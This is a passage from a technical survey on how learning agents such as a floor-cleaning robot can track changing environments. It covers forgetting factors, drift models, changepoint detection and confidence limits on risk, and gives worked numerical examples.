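The simplest remedy is to give each past observation Dⱼ a weight wⱼ between 0 and 1. Nassar and colleagues write the resulting belief as

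P(θ | data) ∝ P(θ) × P(newest observation | θ) × Π P(Dⱼ | θ)^wⱼ,

where the product runs over the past observations. Plain Bayesian updating sets every weight to 1. A forgetting factor λ gives an observation that is k steps old the weight λᵏ. For the floor robot, this takes two running totals, s for slips and f for safe steps, and three operations per step:

1. Multiply s and f by λ.
2. Add 1 to s if the robot slipped, or 1 to f if it did not.
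3. Set the belief to Beta(1 + s, 1 + f).

The 1s in the last line are the uniform prior, which the robot must store separately from the data. If it multiplied the prior by λ too, the slip count would shrink towards zero on a dry floor, and the robot's belief would put almost all its weight on a slip probability near zero.

With λ = 0.9, the weights of all the observations add up to at most 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. After a long dry spell, s is 0, f is 10 and the belief is Beta(1, 11), with a mean of 8%. The floor then gets wet, and the robot slips on the third, sixth and ninth of its next ten steps. After those ten steps, the dry steps have a combined weight of 3.5 and the three slips have a combined weight of 2.0. The belief is about Beta(3, 9), with a mean of 25%, compared with 3.6% under plain updating.

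Forgetting old evidence makes the robot too cautious on the dry floor. However many safe steps it takes, its estimate of the slip chance never falls below 8%, because it retains at most ten steps' worth of evidence. It would also fail its own test of being 90% confident that the slip chance is under 10%, and so would stand still on a safe floor. The table shows how λ affects both estimates, assuming the slips are spread evenly over the ten wet steps.

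| Forgetting factor | Total weight of past data | Mean slip chance after a long dry spell | Mean after ten wet steps with three slips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 5 | 14% | 33% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 8% | 25% |
| 0.95 | 20 | 5% | 15% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 1% | 4% |

A short memory also makes the estimate noisier. On a floor that stays wet, the estimate for λ = 0.9 fluctuates with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points, compared with about 3 for λ = 0.99. But a long memory makes the estimate lag behind gradual change. Suppose tread wear raises the slip chance by 0.1 percentage points per step. Ignoring the prior, the average age of the evidence is nine steps for λ = 0.9, so the estimate is about 0.9 points too low. For λ = 0.99, the average age is 99 steps and the estimate is 9.9 points too low. Without forgetting, the lag grows for as long as the robot runs. The best λ therefore depends on how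 fast the environment drifts, which the agent usually doesn't know.

A sliding window keeps the last w observations at full weight and drops the rest. A window of ten steps gives the same 8% estimate on a dry floor as λ = 0.9, but ten wet steps replace all the dry observations and bring the estimate to 33%. The robot has to store the individual observations so that it can drop the oldest. The estimate can also jump when there has been no new slip and the floor hasn't changed. If a robot on a dry floor slips once, its estimate stays at 17% for ten steps and then falls back to 8% when the slip leaves the window.

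Periodic resets are a cruder method. Every H steps, the robot deletes its data and returns to the uniform prior. This prior fails the robot's safety rule, so every reset requires another round of supervised trials. The data may also be almost H steps out of date just before a reset.

All these methods can discard data that would become useful again. Once the spill dries, the floor behaves as it did before, but a robot that has discarded its data from the dry floor must learn that behavior from scratch. Nassar and colleagues' method, Bayes with Adaptive Memory, stores past batches of data and selects which to use each time a new batch arrives. It searches for the set of old batches that makes the new data most probable, with an optional penalty on beliefs far from the prior. Since t stored batches allow 2ᵗ possible sets, the method searches greedily instead of trying them all.

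Nassar and colleagues tested their method on a simulated cart that had to swing up a pole while gravity changed between several values. When a value was new, the method returned to its prior and learned about as fast as an agent that had reset. When an earlier value came back, the method recovered quickly, while agents that had reset had to relearn the dynamics. Each batch in this test was a whole trajectory, which contains much more information about gravity than a single step contains about a floor. Nassar and colleagues warn that the choice of batches can overfit when new data are scarce.

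### Modelling the drift

Forgetting rules work without an explicit model of how the environment changes. An alternative is to model the change and apply Bayes' rule as usual. In the most common version, the unknown quantity follows a random walk, moving at every step by a small random amount with mean zero and variance Q. The Kalman filter, a standard algorithm for tracking a moving quantity from noisy measurements, updates the belief exactly if the noise is Gaussian and the measurements are linear in the unknown quantity.

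Suppose the robot measures the grip of its wheels directly, and each measurement y has noise variance R. Its belief about the grip is a Gaussian with mean μ and variance V. Each step has two parts.

Predict: μ stays the same, and V becomes V + Q.

Update: K = V / (V + R), then μ becomes μ + K (y − μ), and V becomes (1 − K) V.

The gain K is the fraction of the gap between estimate and measurement that each update closes. If Q is zero, K shrinks towards zero as data accumulate, and the robot almost stops learning. If Q is positive, the variance and the gain settle at positive values. For measurement noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 and drift with a standard deviation of 0.01 per step, K settles at about 0.095, so each measurement closes about 9.5% of the gap, much as it would with a forgetting factor of about 0.9.

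The prediction step also runs when there is nothing to measure. If the robot stands still for 1,000 time steps, the standard deviation of its belief about the grip grows from 0.03 to 0.32. This is useful in a cautious agent, which should become less sure over time about a floor it avoids. A forgetting factor has a similar effect only if the designer applies it at every time step, including those without an observation.

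Choosing Q raises the same difficulty as choosing λ, and Q describes only gradual change. Suppose the grip drops suddenly from 0.8 to 0.3. After ten more measurements, ignoring noise, the filter's estimate is 0.48. This is much closer than the 0.75 estimated by a model that assumes fixed grip and has 100 earlier measurements. However, the filter's belief does not widen after the drop. Its standard deviation is still 0.03, so the true grip is about six standard deviations from the estimate.

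Duran-Martin gives another reason to let parameters vary over time. A model chosen for practical reasons, such as a neural network, may not match the real process at all. Time-varying parameters let the model adjust where it fits badly.

A Gaussian process can represent drift through its kernel. One common choice multiplies the ordinary kernel by a factor that shrinks with the time between two observations:

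k(z, z′) × ρ^|t − t′|, with ρ slightly below 1.

In the earlier example with a single observation, the prediction at a nearby input had mean 0.41 and variance 0.26. If ρ = 0.99 and the observation is 50 steps old, the kernel value falls from 0.9 to 0.54, the mean falls to 0.25, and the variance rises to 0.73. After 200 steps, the variance is 0.99 and the observation has almost no effect. TVSafeOpt, an algorithm for tuning a system's settings under safety constraints, also uses a kernel that includes time.

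### The BONE framework

Many methods handle changing environments, and they come from fields that often work separately. *A unifying framework for generalised Bayesian online learning in non-stationary environments* (Duran-Martin, Sánchez-Betancourt and colleagues, 2024) sorts them by five design choices, in a framework called BONE.

Three of the choices concern the model:

- The measurement model specifies how the unknown parameters produce observations. For the floor robot, each step is a slip with probability p.
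- The auxiliary variable records information about change. It might be the number of steps since the last changepoint, the probability that a change has just happened, or the index of one of several competing models. A method for steady drift can do without one.
- The conditional prior is the belief about the parameters just before the next observation, given the auxiliary variable and past data.

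The other two are algorithms. The designer needs one to update the belief about the parameters for each value of the auxiliary variable, and another to give each value a weight. The final prediction is the weighted average of the predictions for each value.

For many methods, the conditional prior is the main difference. With μ and V for the mean and variance after the last update, and μ₀ and V₀ for the original prior, four common versions are:

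| Assumption about change | Mean before the next observation | Variance before the next observation |
|---|---|---|
| None | μ | V |
| Random walk | μ | V + Q |
| Decay towards the prior, at rate γ | γμ + (1 − γ)μ₀ | γ²V + (1 − γ²)V₀ |
| Reset | μ₀ | V₀ |

When no data arrive, the random walk keeps the old mean and lets the variance grow without limit, whereas the decay returns both mean and variance to the prior. The decay suits a quantity that fluctuates around a normal level. A safe agent that uses it needs a cautious prior, because it will rely on that prior whenever it lacks recent data.

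The choice of auxiliary variable largely determines how much computation the agent needs. The number of possible values grows by one at each step if the variable is the number of steps since the last changepoint, and doubles if it is the full list of past changepoints. Duran-Martin and colleagues describe the usual remedy, keeping only the K most probable values.

In the experiments, performance depended heavily on matching the method to the type of change. One test used weather data to predict electricity demand an hour ahead, with 31,912 observations spanning the start of the Covid pandemic. The daily pattern of demand changed in March 2020. A random-walk method adapted quickly, as did the proposed hybrid, which decays towards the prior and resets only when the evidence for a changepoint is strong enough. A method that could only reset adapted more slowly, apparently because the change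 was not abrupt enough to trigger a reset. The hybrid had the lowest error over the whole dataset.

In a simulated classification task with slow drift and occasional jumps, the random walk, the decay and the hybrid performed about equally well. The reset-only method did worst when it tracked a single possible time since the last changepoint, but it beat the hybrid once it tracked enough possible times. These tests measured prediction error and, in a simple decision task, the amount of reward lost, so they provide little evidence about safety, which depends on how wrong the error bars are in the worst moments after a change.

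### A bound that includes drift

Iten and colleagues work out how stale data affect the error bars of a Gaussian process. In their setting, the true dynamics fₙ stay fixed during episode n but may change before the next one. They measure each change with the norm defined by the kernel, ‖fₙ₊₁ − fₙ‖. If kernel values never exceed 1, a change with norm 0.1 moves the function by at most 0.1 at any input.

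The variation budget P_N is an assumed upper limit on the sum of these changes over N episodes:

Σ ‖fₙ₊₁ − fₙ‖ ≤ P_N.

The budget limits the total change but not its timing. A hundred changes of size 0.1 and a single change of size 10 both use up a budget of 10.

To the error bound for fixed dynamics, β posterior standard deviations, Iten and colleagues add a term for drift, which they adapt from an earlier result for changing functions. If the model uses only data from episode m onwards, then with probability at least 1 − δ

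|fₙ(z) − mean(z)| ≤ β × sd(z) + ξ × Σ ‖fₛ₊₁ − fₛ‖,

where the sum covers the changes since episode m. The coefficient ξ grows with the square root of the number of episodes in the data and with the square root of the information gain γ, which measures how much that number of episodes could reveal about the function.

Adding older data usually reduces sd(z) but increases the drift term. If the drift is the same in each episode, doubling the window makes the drift term at least 2.8 times as large, because the sum doubles and ξ grows by a factor of at least √2.

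The bound is more useful for understanding how the error scales than for setting error bars. An agent does not observe how much the dynamics change, so a designer has to assume a limit. The constants can also be very large. With kernel values of at most 1, a noise variance of 0.01, ten episodes of data and an information gain of 5, ξ is about 1,400. If the dynamics change by 0.001 per episode, the function can drift by at most 0.01 in total, yet the drift term is about 14.

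### Choosing the window

Iten and colleagues use dynamic regret to judge an agent in a changing environment. For each episode, they subtract the expected return of the agent's policy from that of the best policy under that episode's dynamics, then sum these differences over all episodes. If the best possible gait earns 10 on a dry floor and 6 on a wet one, a robot that earns 4 on the wet floor has a regret of 2 for that episode. Measured against the dry-floor optimum, its regret would be 6, but 4 of that would be due to the wet floor rather than the robot's policy.

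They analyse two algorithms. R-OMBRL empties its data buffer every H episodes, and SW-OMBRL keeps the last w episodes. Writing p for H or w, both satisfy

regret = Õ( N √(γₚ³ / p) + γₚ p^(3/2) P_N ),

where γₚ is the information gain from p episodes and Õ leaves out constants, the episode length and logarithmic factors. The part without P_N is the cost of learning from limited data, and for common kernels it falls as p grows. The part with P_N is the cost of drift, which rises with p.

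Setting p proportional to γ_N^(1/4) √N balances the two powers of N and gives a regret of order γ_N^(11/8) (1 + P_N) N^(3/4). If P_N grows only logarithmically with N, then for common kernels the total regret grows more slowly than N, so the average regret per episode tends to zero, but slowly. Ignoring the information gain and the budget, halving the average regret takes 16 times as many episodes.

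The designer can choose this window without knowing P_N but must know the number of episodes in advance. In some cases, a standard trick removes that requirement by restarting the algorithm in periods that double in length. If the designer knows P_N, treating γ as constant and minimizing the bound gives a window proportional to √(N / P_N), so the window should be half as long when the environment drifts four times as fast.

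If a robot's wheels wear by the same amount in every episode, the budget grows in proportion to N. The drift part of the bound then grows at least in proportion to N, whatever the window, so the result no longer guarantees that average regret tends to zero. This is expected, since the agent always has something new to learn.

The corresponding regret bound for an agent that keeps all its data grows more slowly than N only if the dynamics never change. Iten and colleagues conclude that an agent must limit the influence of old data when change persists. The bound alone cannot prove this, because actual regret may be lower than its upper bound. Their experiments provide the evidence that keeping all the data performs badly.

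### Tests on simulated robots and a car

The experiments compare the two algorithms with SOMBRL, a similar method that never discards data. In every experiment, the robot's motors weaken over time. In the simplest test, Gaussian processes modelled a pendulum whose maximum torque fell by half, starting at episode 10. Over five random seeds, SOMBRL's cumulative regret kept growing linearly after the change, while both algorithms with limited memory adapted.

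Gaussian processes are too slow for larger robots, so the other tests used ensembles of five neural networks. Iten and colleagues reduced motor strength at three different rates in a pendulum, a simulated two-legged runner and a one-legged hopper. Limiting the data lowered regret in every case. In further tests on more simulated robots, the motors started at full strength and later weakened, in most cases to 30% of the original. All the methods performed similarly before the motors weakened, but SOMBRL accumulated much more regret than the others afterwards.

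The windows in these tests ranged from 20 episodes for the pendulum to 1,200 for a walking robot. Iten and colleagues tuned the window length for each robot, which a designer could not easily do for a change that has not happened yet. The simulated agents also used "soft resets", which periodically moved the networks' weights 20% of the way towards fresh random values, and some of the improvement may have come from these resets.

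A test on a real remote-controlled car avoids this complication because it left out the soft resets and the two methods differed only in their data buffers. The car had to turn and park at a target. With full throttle, the best approach was to slide into place. After episode 14, the maximum throttle fell to 25% of its initial value over three episodes, so the car had to park without sliding. By episode 30, R-OMBRL could do this but SOMBRL could not. The results cover six seeds.

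The timing favoured R-OMBRL, however, because it reset every 15 episodes and so emptied its buffer just as the throttle began to fall. If the decline had begun soon after a reset, old data would have stayed in the buffer for most of the next 15 episodes. Iten and colleagues leave abrupt and cyclic changes, and windows that adapt to the data, to future work.

### Optimism without a safety constraint

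Iten and colleagues' algorithms seek reward optimistically and enforce no safety constraint. In each episode, they choose the policy that maximizes

predicted return + λ × predicted uncertainty along the trajectory,

where λ is now the weight on exploration. The uncertainty counts as a bonus, so the agent prefers actions whose results it cannot predict well, provided the predicted reward is not much lower. This speeds up learning after a reset. On the floor, it could send the robot onto the wet patch because it knows little about it. The experiments measured regret and return, and did not count safety violations.

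Adding a safety constraint would also change the role of drift. Iten and colleagues bound the difference between a policy's predicted and true return by two terms, one for uncertainty along the trajectory and one for drift. The drift term is the same for every policy, so an algorithm that only ranks policies by reward can leave it out. But a safety limit depends on the actual level of cost. If the model predicts a cost of 4 against a budget of 5, and drift could add 2, the policy may exceed its budget, even though drift could add 2 to every other policy as well. A safe agent has to include this margin in its estimate of risk, so its designer needs a defensible limit on how much the environment has changed since the agent collected its data.

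## Noticing sudden change

A forgetting factor discards old evidence at the same rate whether or not the environment has changed. If the floor robot forgets fast enough to react quickly to spills, its estimate of slipperiness will therefore be poor on every dry day. It would do better to keep all its dry-floor data until it sees some sign of a spill and then drop them at once. To do this, it needs a belief about when the floor last changed as well as a belief about how slippery the floor is.

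*Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) showed how to compute such a belief exactly, one observation at a time. *Thompson Sampling in Switching Environments with Bayesian Online Change Point Detection* (2013) reports that Fearnhead and Liu reached the same result independently, and applies the method to a simple decision problem whose rewards switch at unknown times.

### Run length and hazard rate

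The run length r is the number of observations since the last changepoint. If the robot knew r, it could apply Bayes' rule to the last r observations and ignore everything older. Because it doesn't know r, it keeps a separate belief about the floor for each possible value of r, along with the probability that the value is correct.

The hazard rate H is the assumed probability that a changepoint occurs at a given step. If spills are equally likely at every step and happen once in 100 steps on average, H is 1/100. It can also depend on the time since the last change:

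H(τ) = P(gap between changes = τ) / P(gap between changes ≥ τ).

A floor that the cleaners mop every night at ten has a hazard near zero all day and near one at ten o'clock.

Adams and MacKay assume that the environment after a changepoint has nothing to do with the one before it. A new run therefore starts from the original prior, which for the robot is Beta(1, 1). Each new observation x leads to six operations:

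1. Score. For every run length r, compute πᵣ, the probability that the belief for r gave to x.
2. Grow. Multiply the weight of r by πᵣ and by 1 − H, and give the result to run length r + 1.
3. Reset. Multiply the weight of every r by πᵣ and by H, add up the results, and give the sum to run length 0.
4. Normalize. Divide all the weights by their total, so that they become probabilities.
5. Update. Add x to the belief of every run that continued, and give run length 0 the prior.
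6. Predict. Average the predictions of all the beliefs, weighted by the probabilities of their run lengths.

The robot weights its next prediction by the probability that a change took place, so it never has to decide whether one did. If that probability is 34%, the new run counts for 34% of the prediction.

Adams and MacKay suggest keeping the growing list of run lengths short by dropping the least probable ones when their combined probability is below a threshold such as 1 in 10,000. The average computation per step then depends on how long runs usually last, not on how long the robot has been operating.

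### Two slips on the floor

Take the robot with the belief Beta(1, 99), and suppose for simplicity that it is certain all 98 dry steps came from the present floor. With a hazard of 1/100, there is a 1% chance that the floor changes just before the next step. Then the robot slips. A new floor had a 50% chance of producing that slip and the old one had a 1% chance:

change: 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005

no change: 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099.

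The probability of a change is 0.005 / 0.0149, or 34%. A slip on the next step has probability 2/3 under the new run and 2/101 under the old one. If it happens, the probability that the floor changed before the first slip rises to 94%, ignoring a further change between the two slips.

The table gives the same calculation for other observations and for a hazard of 1/1000.

| Observations | Chance of a change, H = 1/100 | Risk of slipping next, H = 1/100 | Chance of a change, H = 1/1000 | Risk of slipping next, H = 1/1000 |
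|---|---|---|---|---|
| One slip | 34% | 24% | 5% | 5% |
| Two slips in a row | 94% | 71% | 63% | 48% |
| Three slips in a row | 99.8% | 80% | 98% | 78% |
| One slip, then three safe steps | 5% | 3.5% | 0.5% | 2% |

The hazard matters a great deal after the first slip but hardly at all by the third. The robot's safety rule requires at least 90% confidence that the slip chance is under 10%. After one slip, that confidence is 67% with the higher hazard, so the robot stops. With the lower hazard it is 95%, so the robot takes another step on what may be a wet floor.

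The 71% estimate is much too high for a floor whose true slip chance is 30%, because the new run contains only two observations and both were slips. The error makes the robot too careful here, but this results from the uniform prior. With a prior that favored dry floors, the new run would have gained weight more slowly, and its slip estimate would then have been too low.

With a constant hazard, the probability of run length 0 is H after every observation, whatever its value, because step 3 always moves the same share of the total weight. An alarm based on that probability will therefore never go off. The evidence for a change just before the slip appears in the probability of run length 1.

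Adams and MacKay tried the method on 4,050 measurements taken while drilling a well, three years of stock returns and a century of coal-mining disasters. In the well data, the inferred run length dropped to zero where the rock visibly changed, and the error bars widened immediately afterward. The Gaussian beliefs in the previous sections lacked this widening. The paper plots these results but does not report how many changes the method missed.

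### Beliefs that age

The hazard also applies while the robot isn't looking. If it leaves a corridor and comes back 20 steps later, the chance that the corridor has changed in the meantime is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18%. Its expected risk of slipping there is

0.82 × 1% + 0.18 × 50% ≈ 10%,

up from 1% when it left. In terms of the algorithm, a step without an observation is one where every πᵣ equals 1, so the robot runs the growth and reset operations and skips the scoring.

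Under a hazard rate, the belief keeps its sharp peak near zero and gains a low, flat part that covers all other slip chances, whereas a random walk would have spread the belief out around its old mean. The flat part triggers the safety rule, which closes the corridor after 12 unobserved steps if the hazard is 1/100 and after 118 if it is 1/1000. In the long run, the belief returns to the prior.

The hazard has to be the rate of change for whatever the belief describes. In a building with 100 rooms and one spill every 100 steps, an average room gets a spill only once in 10,000 steps. If the designer uses the building's rate for each room, the robot will soon avoid every room it hasn't just visited.

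### Segments of experience

The floor robot can update its counts directly, but an agent with a camera or a dozen joints needs a learned model. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2022) combined run-length inference with a latent-context encoder in *An Adaptive Deep RL Method for Non-Stationary Environments with Piecewise Stable Context*. Their method, SeCBAD, drops VariBAD's assumption of one fixed task at a time.

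For each candidate length of the current segment, SeCBAD's encoder takes only the transitions inside that segment and outputs a Gaussian over the latent context. A decoder then predicts the next state and reward from that context. πᵣ measures how well this prediction fits the observed state and reward, and the rest of the calculation follows the same recursion. The policy receives the physical state and the belief about the context.

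On five simulated robot tasks whose target direction, speed or location changed within an episode, SeCBAD scored higher than a plain recurrent network, a method that models context changes as a Markov process, and VariBAD. The recurrent network and the Markov method did fairly well on tasks where a single transition was enough to reveal the new target. In one robot episode, SeCBAD merged two segments because the target direction had barely changed, which did no harm. In a test on bandwidth control for video calls, with three random seeds, SeCBAD came close to a policy that received the true network conditions.

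These results are about reward, and in the robot experiments the goal changed while the physics stayed the same. Training also used noisy readings of the true context from the simulator. A designer could get such readings for simulated wet floors, but the encoder would then be only as good as the simulation.

The full belief is an average over segment lengths, but Chen and colleagues gave the policy only the context for the most probable length, and report little loss of performance. This shortcut matters more for safety than for reward. After the floor robot's first slip, the most probable segment is still the old one, which gives a 2% risk of another slip, while the average gives 24%. An agent that maximizes reward may lose little by waiting for one more observation before it reacts. But a robot that has to keep the risk under 10% would keep walking if it used the shortcut, because its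 estimate would still be 2%.

### Several histories at once

In *ARCADE*, Yadav, Das and colleagues (2025) built a version fast enough to fly a small drone. A neural network learns useful features of the dynamics in advance and then stays fixed. During flight, the method updates only a linear layer on top of the network, and Bayes' rule gives an exact formula for this update, like the one for the hidden parameter w.

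At each step, ARCADE extends every history it is tracking in two ways, one where the dynamics changed and one where they did not. If the dynamics did not change, the old posterior becomes the new prior as usual. If they did, the new prior keeps the old mean, but its precision is multiplied by β², with β between 0 and 1. ARCADE then keeps the K histories with the best scores and averages their predictions.

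Discounting the posterior makes sense when a change leaves part of the old knowledge intact, as when a drone drops its load but keeps the same propellers. The amount of forgetting depends on β, and the published settings are mild. For a simulated cart with a pole, β was 0.9, so one declared change widens the error bars by 11%. For the drone it was 0.997, which widens them by 0.3%. At that setting, it would take about 115 declared changes without new data to halve the precision. So on the drone, ARCADE works more like a forgetting factor that switches on when predictions fail than like a reset.

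The cart test consisted of ten runs of 120 steps, with a sideways push and a 10% cut in both masses at steps 0, 40 and 80. The cumulative prediction error was 5.8 with changepoints and 10.3 without them, compared with 12.5 for a Gaussian process and 24.0 for the same model without online updates.

The real drone flew figure-eights with a load swinging from a cable and released the load in mid-flight. In the hardest condition, a 175-gram load at 2.5 metres per second, the average tracking error was:

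- 26.9 cm for a controller with a fixed model;
- 13.5 cm with Bayesian updates but no changepoints;
- 12.0 cm with changepoints as well.

Nine tenths of the improvement came from updating the model at all. Adding changepoints made a smaller difference, although an average over the whole flight understates their benefit just after the drop, when Yadav and colleagues report that the method using them recovered fastest. Tracking more histories also reduced the error, from 12.8 cm with five histories to 11.8 cm with twenty, but using thirty brought no further improvement.

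The weights on the histories may not be reliable as probabilities. The paper's score counts each prediction error twice, once directly and once through the probability of a change, which already depends on that error. Scoring the floor robot's first slip this way would give a 96% chance of a change instead of 34%. That may be harmless, or even useful, for tracking a path, but a safety rule that requires 90% confidence depends on the correct probability. Yadav and colleagues leave a systematic study of calibration to future work.

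### Environments that return

If the floor alternates between the same two conditions, the robot doesn't have to start each run from the prior. It can reuse old data, as in Nassar and colleagues' method, or store a model of each known environment and infer which one is active. With stored models, the robot uses the same update as for candidate environments, but before every observation it moves a fraction H of each candidate's probability to the others, so that none ever reaches zero.

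If a robot slips on 1% of its steps on a dry floor and 30% on a wet one, the hazard is 1/100, and the robot is certain that the floor is dry, one slip raises the probability of "wet" to 23% and a second raises it to 90%. This is no faster than before, but the robot's estimate afterward is more accurate. It expects to slip on 27% of its steps, close to the true 30%, whereas the robot that started afresh expected 71%.

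Zhang and Zheng (2026), in *BAPR*, tested this kind of memory on a simulated two-legged runner. Each of four modes reverses the sign of three of the runner's six motor commands, and the mode changes every 250 steps without notice. BAPR uses a set of networks to infer from each transition which motor signal produced it, then compares that signal with the one each mode would have produced from the command. It keeps a probability for each mode, with a hazard of 1/500, and flips the signs of its next command to suit the most probable mode.

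In a preregistered test with ten separately trained policies, BAPR scored higher on average than all three comparison methods, and the 95% confidence intervals for the differences were above zero. But the test as a whole failed because BAPR beat the standard algorithm SAC with only seven of the ten policies, and the plan required eight. In a later run with five new policies, BAPR scored 3,612. The same controller scored 3,827 when given the true mode and 513 when it made no correction.

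The set-up is close to ideal for memory, because there are exactly four modes, the designers know them all, and the networks were trained on 178,000 labelled transitions. A motor that loses half its power would fit none of the four modes, just as the dusty floor fitted neither candidate. A designer can guard against this by reserving part of the hazard for an unknown environment with a broad prior, but the system will then recognise familiar environments more slowly.

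### False alarms and detection delay

A designer who wants the robot to take a specific action after a change, such as stopping and calling for help, has to set a threshold for acting. Any threshold trades false alarms against delay. This tradeoff can be calculated exactly for the floor, where the robot slips on 1% of steps when it is dry and 30% when it is wet.

| Rule for raising the alarm | Average steps to a false alarm on a dry floor | Average steps to the alarm on a wet floor | Average slips by then |
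|---|---|---|---|
| First slip | 100 | 3.3 | 1 |
| Second slip within ten steps of the last | 1,150 | 6.8 | 2.0 |
| Two slips in a row | 10,100 | 14.4 | 4.3 |
| Three slips in a row | 1,010,100 | 51.5 | 15.4 |

The hazard rate has much the same effect as these rules. *Bayesian Online Change Point Detection for Baseline Shifts* (2022) notes that a larger hazard rate makes the detector more sensitive. Yadav and colleagues suggest rates between 0.01 and 0.10 for their method and warn that higher rates cause spurious resets.

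After each false alarm, the robot throws away good data or stands still on a safe floor. Extra caution can itself be dangerous. An earlier version of BAPR used run lengths to make its policy more conservative after surprising events. On a simulated walking robot it scored 317, while a robust method that did not adapt scored 363. Zhang and Zheng suggest that random stumbles set off false alarms, which made the policy more conservative just when the robot needed precise movements to regain its balance. This explanation is tentative, because they also say that the task was too hard for all the methods.

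Delay is usually the worse problem for safety. Between the change and its detection, the robot's belief is wrong but has little uncertainty, so the safety rule lets the robot keep walking at its dry-floor speed. On the real floor, the robot learns about the spill by slipping, which is itself the accident. This is also why delay limits every guarantee for changing environments.

BAPR identified the mode correctly on 98.55% of steps, with a median delay of three steps, but its errors were concentrated just after switches. Its estimate was wrong 99.8% of the time in the first step after a switch and 47% of the time on average over the first eight. That is just under four wrong steps in each 250-step block, or about 1.5%, which matches the overall error rate. The first error is unavoidable because the agent must act before it can observe how the new environment responds. During the few steps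 when the estimate was wrong, the commands to some of the motors had the wrong sign. The simulated runner lost some reward but carried on, since its episodes do not end when it falls. A real robot might have fallen and been unable to get up. When Zhang and Zheng tried the approach on a simulated four-legged robot, it failed their safety check.

Smaller changes take longer to notice and can do more harm in total. If a thin film of water raises the chance of slipping to 5% instead of 30%, the rule "second slip within ten steps" takes 70 steps to respond instead of seven. By then the robot has slipped 3.5 times on average, compared with twice on the wetter floor.

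A more informative sensor is the surest way to shorten the delay. In the example from the previous section, a direct measurement of grip fell from 0.8 to 0.3 with a noise of 0.1. With a hazard of 1/100 and a uniform prior over grips from 0 to 1, one reading of 0.3 raises the probability of a change to 99.6%, perhaps before the robot has slipped. A faulty reading of 0.3 would raise it just as much, so the designer also has to model how the sensor fails.

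Observation alone is not enough if the robot's actions are uninformative. Zhang and Zheng prove a simple version of this, showing that no method can tell two modes apart better than a coin toss if both would respond identically to every command the agent gives. For example, a robot cannot tell whether a motor's sign has flipped if it sends that motor no command.

### When the agent itself has changed

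An agent that keeps learning also changes its own behaviour, and some detectors cannot distinguish this from a change in the environment. Suppose the robot slips on 1% of its steps on a dry floor when it walks slowly and on 10% when it walks fast. After a day with few slips, it speeds up. It now slips ten times as often, and if its belief update ignores walking speed, it concludes that the floor is wet. It slows down, slips less, concludes that the floor has dried, and speeds up again.

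The remedy is to detect changes in P(s′ | s, a), the probability of each next state given the current state and action, instead of changes in the overall failure rate. Chen and colleagues show in a footnote why this works in the recursion. The probability that the policy chose the action is the same constant factor in the weight of every segment length, so it cancels when the weights are normalized, and a change of policy alone does not count as evidence that the environment changed.

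The earlier version of BAPR shows how easily a detector can lose this property. Its surprise score combined unusual rewards, disagreement among the networks that estimate future reward, and how much those networks' weights had recently changed. The agent's own training can shift all three even when the environment has not changed.

Conditioning on the action removes the problem only if the model is accurate for the new actions. A faster gait takes the robot into states where its model has little data and makes larger errors, and those errors look like a changepoint if the error bars are too narrow. To check, the robot can return to its old gait in a familiar place. If its old predictions hold there, the floor probably hasn't changed and the model needs more data on the new gait. If they fail, a change in the floor is the more likely cause.

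## Turning a belief into an estimate of risk

A safety rule compares a number with a limit. The simplest number to use is the expected risk, the chance of harm averaged over the belief. For the floor robot, that is the mean of its Beta distribution. The mean does not show how much evidence supports it. Beta(1, 19) and Beta(10, 190) both have a mean slip chance of 5%, but a robot that starts from a uniform prior reaches the first after 18 steps and the second after 198. The probability that the slip chance is above 10% is 14% under Beta(1, 19) and below 1% under Beta(10, 190). The robot's 90% confidence rule therefore blocks the step under the first belief and allows it under the second.

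A computer can calculate these probabilities exactly from a single Beta distribution. The calculation is harder when the danger is several moves away and depends on many uncertain transition probabilities. Mitta and colleagues developed an approximate method for that case, based on Dirichlet counts.

### Risk over the next few steps

The method assumes that the agent can see every state within a certain number of steps and tell which ones are unsafe. The m-step risk of an action is the probability of entering an unsafe state within m steps if the agent takes that action and then behaves as safely as it knows how. Without the assumption of safe behavior afterwards, the definition would be circular, because risk depends on the agent's later actions, which depend on its estimates of risk. Mitta and colleagues also find this assumption natural, and compare the agent to a pilot learning to fly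 a remote-controlled helicopter, who lifts off, lands at once, and makes longer flights as confidence grows.

The agent computes the risk backwards. Let p̄(s′ | s, a) be the mean of its belief about each transition probability. Unsafe states have a risk of 1 throughout. For safe states,

risk₀(s) = 0

riskₙ₊₁(s, a) = Σ p̄(s′ | s, a) riskₙ(s′)

riskₙ(s) = the smallest riskₙ(s, a) over all actions a.

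Suppose the robot is about to step onto the last tile before a stairwell. Averaged over its belief, the chance of sliding over the tile and down the stairs is 5%. If it stays on the tile, its safest next action is to back away, which has a 2% chance of ending in a fall. The one-step risk is 5%, and the two-step risk is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.02, or 6.9%.

### A limit with a stated confidence

These figures use only the means. To find out how uncertain the risk is, Mitta and colleagues treat it as a function of the unknown transition probabilities. In the stairwell example the function is x + (1 − x)y, where x is the chance of sliding over the tile and y is the chance of falling while backing away. They replace this function with a straight-line approximation around the means, which gives

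variance of risk ≈ Σ (∂risk/∂pⱼ) (∂risk/∂pₖ) Cov(pⱼ, pₖ).

The sum covers every state-action pair and, within each pair, every two outcomes j and k. Covariances between different state-action pairs are zero because each pair has its own counts.

In the example, the slopes are 0.98 for x and 0.95 for y. If the beliefs are Beta(1, 19) for x and Beta(1, 49) for y, their standard deviations are 4.8 and 2.0 percentage points. The two-step risk then has a standard deviation of 5.0 percentage points.

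Cantelli's inequality turns a mean and a variance into a confidence limit. Whatever the shape of a distribution, at least a fraction C of its probability lies at or below

limit = mean + standard deviation × √(C / (1 − C)).

For 90% confidence the multiplier is exactly 3, so the limit for the stairwell is 6.9% + 3 × 5.0%, or about 22%. The multiplier rises to 4.4 for 95% confidence and 9.9 for 99%. If the belief were known to be Gaussian, 1.3 standard deviations would be enough for 90%. The inequality requires a larger multiplier because it assumes nothing about the shape of the belief.

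The stated confidence is still approximate because the mean and variance are approximations. Mitta and colleagues prove that the estimated risk converges to the true risk, but the proof requires the agent to try every reachable state-action pair infinitely often, and a safe agent deliberately avoids some of them. The proof also assumes that the transition probabilities never change.

### The limit on the floor

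The table compares Cantelli's limit with the exact limit, both at 90% confidence, for beliefs from the previous two sections. The last row shows the belief after a single slip when the robot allows for changepoints. That belief gives 34% probability to a new floor and 66% to the old one.

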